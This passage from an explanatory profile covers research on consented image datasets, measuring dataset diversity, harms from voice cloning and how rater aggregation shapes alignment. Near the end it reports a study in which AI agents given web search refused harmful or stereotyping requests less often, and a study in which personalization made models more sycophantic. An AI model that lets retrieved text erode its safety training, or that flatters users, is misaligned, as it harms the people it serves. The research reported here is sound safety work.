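| MIAP | No | 1.7% | 151.2 |

The Vendi score rises as the images in a set become less similar. FHIBE scores higher than the other dataset with consent but lower than the three without consent. People in its photographs tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the frame. Many models performed better on FHIBE than on scraped images, so it may miss failures that more cluttered scenes would reveal.

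FHIBE was still large enough to reveal faults in software and their causes. Face detectors did better on people who use "she" than on people who use "he", and for one detector a major reason was that it did worse on bald heads. Software that checks whether two photographs show the same person was less accurate for people who use "she", because their hairstyles varied more. A developer who knows this can make the software less sensitive to hair without having to collect more pictures of women.

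The cost objection is strong for training data and much weaker for test data. At $10.75 each, a billion images would cost almost $11 billion, and Xiang and colleagues say that nobody yet has an ethical way to collect images at the scale training needs. But a test set can be small, and once one company has paid for it, others can use it. According to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE*, some developers had previously not checked for bias because they had no data they could responsibly use. However, FHIBE is limited evidence that others will adopt the recommendations, because the group that wrote them also built it, with a large corporation's money.

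### Measuring diversity

FHIBE is the most diverse dataset in the table if diversity means the share of images from Africa, but not if it means visual variety. In *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) found that dataset makers often claim diversity without saying which kind they mean. Dora Zhao, who led the study, later took part in Papakyriakopoulos's experiment on the values that language models learn. The team did the work at Sony, but Papakyriakopoulos's affiliation on the paper is TUM. The paper won a Best Paper Award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning.

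Papakyriakopoulos and his co-authors turned to measurement theory, which social scientists use to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence. A researcher first defines the concept, then chooses indicators of it that can be counted or observed. For a dataset that claims "diverse weather", the indicator might be the number of images in each weather category. Existing datasets with this claim used between three and nine categories, so the same words described quite different collections.

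The next step is to test reliability, or whether the measurement gives consistent results. If two annotators label the weather in the same images, a common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

where p is the share of images on which they agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of images and chance would produce 50%, κ is 0.6. Makers can also repeat the whole collection and see whether they get a similar mix.

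Finally, researchers test validity, or whether they have measured what they meant to. Two measures of the same kind of diversity should give similar results, and measures of unrelated things should not. In one well-known dataset, the questions about images were meant to be varied, but a model could do well on those beginning "Do you see a" by always answering yes, without using the picture.

Zhao and colleagues reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose makers presented them as more diverse. The makers explained why diversity was needed for only 52.9% of the datasets and gave details of their quality control for 56.3%. For almost half, they used a model's performance as evidence, although a model can improve by learning a shortcut. Of 21 datasets recorded in real-world settings, 13 lacked information on where and when the data came from or who collected them.

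They also examined Segment Anything, a set of 11 million images in which software has outlined the objects. Its makers defined their indicators clearly, but to measure geographic diversity they used software to infer each image's country from its caption. Place names in captions can be ambiguous, since "Georgia" can mean a country or a US state. The makers also did not publish their instructions to photographers, so outsiders could not tell whether they had sought variety or had collected so many images that some variety was inevitable.

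Dataset makers cannot use measurement theory to decide which kind of diversity a dataset should have, and its tests can conflict with their goal. If they want annotators with different views on what is offensive, high agreement may mean that they have excluded the dissenters. The review shows that makers often failed to support their claims, but it does not show that models improve when makers support them. Later researchers have adopted the review's terms. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) uses the five meanings of diversity that Zhao and colleagues identified in the datasets to specify the two it examines: the content of the data and the demographics of the people in it.

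### Harms from synthetic voices

Papakyriakopoulos also studied speech generators, programs that companies build from recordings to produce artificial speech. Some can copy a particular person's voice. In *Not My Voice!*, Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024) classified the harms in 35 incidents from 2019 to 2023, which they found in three public databases and an internal one. Wiebke Hutiri, a colleague at Sony AI in Switzerland, led the study.

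Earlier classifications listed types of harm but did not connect the people who caused them with the people who suffered. The three authors sorted victims by their relation to the speech generator:

| Relation to the generator | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of it | Someone copies a person's voice or makes them "say" things | Voice actors find copies of their voices on sale |
| Interacts with it | A person hears the artificial voice and may be deceived | An executive pays fraudsters who imitate his boss |
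| Suffers due to it | A person is harmed, perhaps without hearing the voice | Police raid a home after a fake emergency call |
| Excluded from it | The system ignores or stereotypes a group | None among the 35 incidents |

They sorted those responsible for harm into creators, who train a system, and deployers, who use an existing one. Either may intend harm or cause it while pursuing something else, such as profit. The researchers found no generator built to do harm. The deliberate harm in the incidents they studied came from people who misused existing tools.

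According to Hutiri and colleagues, a professional association hired the voice actor Beverly Standing and later sold her voice to TikTok without her knowledge. TikTok's users could then make an artificial version of it read out any text. The researchers classify the harm as a result of creation for profit. Standing was the subject of the generator, because others had taken her voice, and she also suffered from it by losing income. They call this an "identity hijack" because the companies wanted a female voice with a North American accent, not Standing's in particular. In identity theft, a criminal copies a voice to pass as its owner.

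More than one party can also share responsibility. In a wave of fake emergency calls in the United States, an anonymous seller used artificial voices to send armed police to people's homes. The police were victims of the deception, but their raids also put the residents in danger.

Tracing an incident this way helps in choosing a remedy. Reviewing products before release can help a company avoid adding a voice feature carelessly, but it will not stop an anonymous caller. To deal with such callers, the authors suggest watermarking generated speech and restricting access to voice-copying tools. Where a company profits from actors' voices, they suggest that the actors negotiate with it collectively.

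The classification depends heavily on press reports and the authors' judgment. They assign the same six harms, including coercion and collusion, to all five voice-actor cases in one group, although the actors' circumstances differed. Two journalists copied their own voices to test security systems, and the authors list this under fraud and financial loss while acknowledging that no harm occurred. The 35 incidents show ways speech generators can hurt people, but not how often each kind of harm occurs.

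The empty category has a similar explanation. A speech generator that works badly for people with speech impediments is unlikely to make the news, so the authors expect that such harm exists but has gone unreported. The speech datasheet could help reveal such harm earlier, since it includes a question for dataset makers about how much impaired speech their data contain.

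## The TUM professorship: whose values language models learn

Papakyriakopoulos returned to Munich in 2024 as Professor of Societal Computing. At Sony, he had worked on how companies should treat the people in their photographs and recordings. One of his main projects at TUM concerns the people who rate language models' answers, because developers use these ratings to teach a model what a good answer looks like.

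The chair combines computer science with social science and ethics. TUM lists among its topics how generative AI affects writers and designers, how to build culturally inclusive models, and how political actors use platforms in election campaigns, the subject of Papakyriakopoulos's early research. His Civic Machines Lab, part of the TUM Think Tank, holds workshops for researchers, companies, NGOs and policymakers. The chair's calendar includes a workshop on AI agents and the future of work in October 2025. AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, for instance by searching the web. Papakyriakopoulos also spoke about agents and work in Singapore that month, at an event the lab organized with two partners, according to TUM Asia's *Seminar*. The calendar also includes a workshop on responsible personalization of language models in February 2026.

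In June 2025 he was a general chair of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) in Athens, where he had studied engineering. His co-chairs were Asia Biega of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and Danaé Metaxa of the University of Pennsylvania. He had presented his work on word embeddings at FAccT five years earlier.

The 2024 conference program had included a study by Chiara Ullstein of TUM, Papakyriakopoulos and nine colleagues, which compared public attitudes to facial analysis software in Argentina, Kenya, Japan and the United States. TUM lists researchers from Kenya and Japan among the study's authors. Papakyriakopoulos's next large survey covered only two countries, but he and his colleagues also used the answers to train models.

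### Asking 1,095 people to judge a language model

Alignment means training a language model to behave in line with human values or preferences. Developers often ask people to rate or compare responses, then train the model to produce more of what the raters liked. When raters disagree, developers usually combine their ratings into one. Pluralistic alignment instead tries to keep the differing values of several groups.

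In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues examined how much it matters who gives the ratings and how developers combine them. Dalia Ali is on Papakyriakopoulos's team in Munich. Dora Zhao, his former collaborator on dataset diversity, was by then at Stanford, and Allison Koenecke, the other co-author, was at Cornell.

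The team took prompts about gender from existing test sets and gave them to a model without safety filters, so that raters would see offensive answers as well as harmless ones. To vary the answers further, they sometimes told the model to reply as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy. They selected 1,761 responses and had them translated into German.

Between September 2024 and January 2025, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each read five of these responses, along with the prompts. They rated each response for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Together they gave 27,375 ratings and were paid about $6,000.

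People who rated the same response gave different scores about 85% of the time. This measure is crude, since it counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as a disagreement, and each response had only about three raters. Three people choosing among five options at random would differ 96% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha is more informative. It is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. For toxicity, it was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each of the groups the team later compared.

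Some of the disagreement followed gender, political and racial lines. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and about 21% lower odds of giving a higher rating for stereotyping. An 18% difference in odds means that if half the women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of the men would. Conservatives had 27.9% higher odds than liberals of giving a better rating for sensitivity, and 27% higher odds for emotional awareness. (The abstract gives the 27.9% figure for emotional awareness, but the detailed results give it for sensitivity.) Black participants rated the responses higher than White participants did on both measures. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five dimensions.

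Chance is unlikely to explain most of these differences. The team made 70 such comparisons and found seven significant effects, all with p-values of about 0.01 or less. Chance alone would produce fewer than one effect that strong. The effect of age is harder to interpret because people aged 51 to 60 found the responses less helpful than the youngest group did, but people in their forties and people over 60 did not.

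### From ratings to a trained model

The team mostly used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that fine-tunes a model directly on pairs of better and worse responses. For a prompt x, let y⁺ be the response with the better rating and y⁻ the other. DPO tracks how training has changed the model's probability of writing a response y:

s(y) = log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

where π₀ is the model before training and π is the model now. A positive s means that the model has become more likely to write y. Training then minimizes

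−log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻))

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The result gets smaller as the model moves probability from the worse response to the better one. Once the gap is wide, widening it further makes little difference, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model has not yet learned to separate.

Ali and her co-authors fine-tuned seven open models this way, each with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with its scores 85% of the time.

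The raters' backgrounds made a small but measurable difference. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants'. This seems backwards, since conservative and Black participants had rated the responses higher on emotional awareness. One possible explanation is that stricter raters teach the model a higher standard.

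The study starts from the idea that people have different standards for toxicity and emotional awareness, but it scores every model by GPT-4o-mini's standard. If GPT-4o-mini's ratings of emotional awareness are closer to liberals' than to conservatives', training on liberals' ratings will appear to work better. The experiment is good evidence that changing the raters changes the model, but weak evidence that one group's feedback makes a model better, particularly since people within each group agreed so little.

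### What a majority vote discards

The team's largest effects came from how they combined the ratings. Suppose three people rate two answers to the same prompt for toxicity, where 5 is the most toxic. They give answer A scores of 2, 2 and 5, and answer B 2, 2 and 1. The table shows what each method keeps from these invented scores and how toxicity changed when Ali and colleagues applied the method to their real data.

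| Method | Answer A | Answer B | What the model can learn | Measured change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 2, 2, 5 | 2, 2, 1 | One rater saw a large difference | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded | 3 | 2 | A is more toxic | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 2 | 2 | No difference | −0.158 |
| One rater at random | 2 or 5 | 2 or 1 | Depends on the rater | −0.146 |
| Full consensus only | Dropped | Dropped | Nothing | −0.039 |

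Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Majority voting can discard a minority's ratings even when the minority objects strongly. In the Munich study of hyperactive users, by contrast, a recommender gave one person's clicks too much weight.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information about safety and that inclusive methods make models safer. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because the methods they compared kept different amounts of data. Keeping every rating left 5,475 toxicity ratings, while majority voting left one label for each of the 1,761 responses. They do not report how many training pairs each method produced. Requiring full consensus would have left only about 260 responses, given how often raters disagreed, so its poor result may simply come from a lack of data.

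Averaging, like majority voting, leaves one label per response, but it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. The number of labels therefore probably doesn't explain most of majority voting's weaker result. Averaging doesn't preserve disagreement either, since scores of 1, 3 and 5 produce the same label as three scores of 3. But a dissenting rater can still move the average, which seems to be why it worked better than majority voting.

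The rating scale also mattered, with five-point ratings reducing toxicity about 22% more than binary ones and three-point ratings falling in between. However, the team made the binary ratings from the five-point ones and left out the neutral ones, so the binary models had less data. People given only two options might also have rated differently.

Models trained on toxicity alone improved on it by 0.243, but models trained on both toxicity and emotional awareness improved on it by only 0.159. Training on both values raised emotional awareness only slightly more than training on toxicity alone did. The team also tried Group Relative Policy Optimization, which has a model write several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Applied to the same two values, this method reduced toxicity by only 0.020.

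These results suggest that a developer's technical choices can matter more than the choice of raters. The gap between majority voting and keeping every rating was 0.084, more than twice the gap between women's and men's feedback. But all seven models were "uncensored" versions, with weak safety training or none, so there was more room to reduce their toxicity than a commercial chatbot's. They were also small, and every prompt concerned gender. The study's sample had relatively few conservatives, older people and people who identify as neither men nor women.

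### Different meanings of pluralism

A model can respond to diverse feedback without representing the people who gave it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works and separated three goals that researchers often mix. They use the example of a city that is deciding whether to expand its car-free streets:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model covers the range of positions that people actually hold.
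- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers faithfully from a given point of view, such as one that puts access for people with limited mobility first.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as people in the city would.

The models that Ali and colleagues trained on a single group's ratings come closest to the steerable kind. To show that these models are steerable, the researchers would have to ask members of each group whether their group's model now answers more as they would want. The toxicity scores do not show that the single model trained on everyone's ratings covers a range of views. Ali and colleagues set out to study how ordinary training flattens differences and whose preferences prevail, and they do not claim to have built a pluralistic system.

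Wu and Bodhwani also explain why a good overall match can mislead. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size prefer option A. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall share right, at 50%, but misrepresents both groups. None of the 29 works that met their stricter criteria pursued Overton pluralism for a particular country or social group.

Personalization, the topic of the February 2026 workshop, goes further by adapting a model to each user. This avoids a single standard for everyone, but it can also make a model more likely to tell people what they want to hear. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* describes tests of 13 models in which user profiles and stored memories worsened several biases, including this tendency.

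### Safety when a model can search

Even a carefully aligned model may behave differently as part of a larger system. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* with four small open models and GPT-4o-mini. Cheng Yu works in Papakyriakopoulos's team, and the other two authors were at Princeton and Stanford. The researchers let the models search Wikipedia or the web, then gave them requests for harmful help and questions that invite stereotypes. For comparison, they used versions of the open models altered not to refuse requests.

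Search made the models more accurate on factual questions and less likely to refuse bad requests. On a test of social stereotypes, Meta's Llama refused 80% of the time without search, 50% with Wikipedia and about 45% with web search. The altered version refused 74% of the time without search. Instructions to consider ethics before searching and to check the answer afterwards helped, but in most cases did not restore the original refusal rate.

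Yu and colleagues write that models with search often behave less safely than altered models without it. Their scores support this claim for stereotypes in several models. But for harmful requests, models with search were safer than the altered ones in almost every comparison, though less safe than the original models.

A single retrieved document produced most of the decline in safety, and retrieving more made little further difference. Better search results did not make the models less safe. On harmless prompts, Llama scored about the same with and without web search. Yu and colleagues suggest that search may shift a model toward summarizing information, or that instructions to find information and answer may override its safety training.

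Their experiments do not settle which explanation is right, because the main comparison adds outside text and changes the model's instructions at the same time. The researchers say that the mere presence of retrieved text destabilizes safety, but to show this they would need to compare models that have identical instructions and differ only in whether they receive documents. The result is still useful to developers, who usually add the instructions and documents together and would need to test the complete system either way.

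### His public views on AI

In an interview for TUM's *NewIn*, Papakyriakopoulos said he wants to uncover and document harms such as discrimination and hate speech, show policymakers how they could regulate technology to prevent them, and develop models that are "fair by design" independently of the big technology companies. He gave the example of a phone whose face recognition was worse at telling Asian users apart, so strangers could sometimes unlock it. He considers the consequences more serious in medicine, hiring and lending.

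He calls himself a creative optimist. He thinks discrimination persists mainly because the problems are complex and have unexpected effects, and that most people in companies and politics want to fix mistakes. He told TUM that companies were already giving fairness more thought, partly because developers now learn about it in training and partly because people have come to see fairer models as more accurate.

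He wants to be independent of the big technology companies, which is difficult in practice. His team could afford to collect its own ratings, but it relied on an OpenAI model to score the results, and an OpenAI program for researchers partly supported the study of search.

In the interview, Papakyriakopoulos gives a general aim for regulation but no specific proposals. In the paper with Ali, he is more concrete, recommending that developers regularly check which groups dominate their feedback data and whether their methods suppress minority judgments. He does not discuss catastrophic risks from AI in the interview, so his position on them cannot be inferred from it.

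He named the speed of AI development as the biggest challenge. A student had told him that the model in their experiments was too old, although they had developed it only six months earlier. GPT-4o-mini, which his team used as a judge in one of the 2025 studies and as a test subject in the other, came out in 2024.
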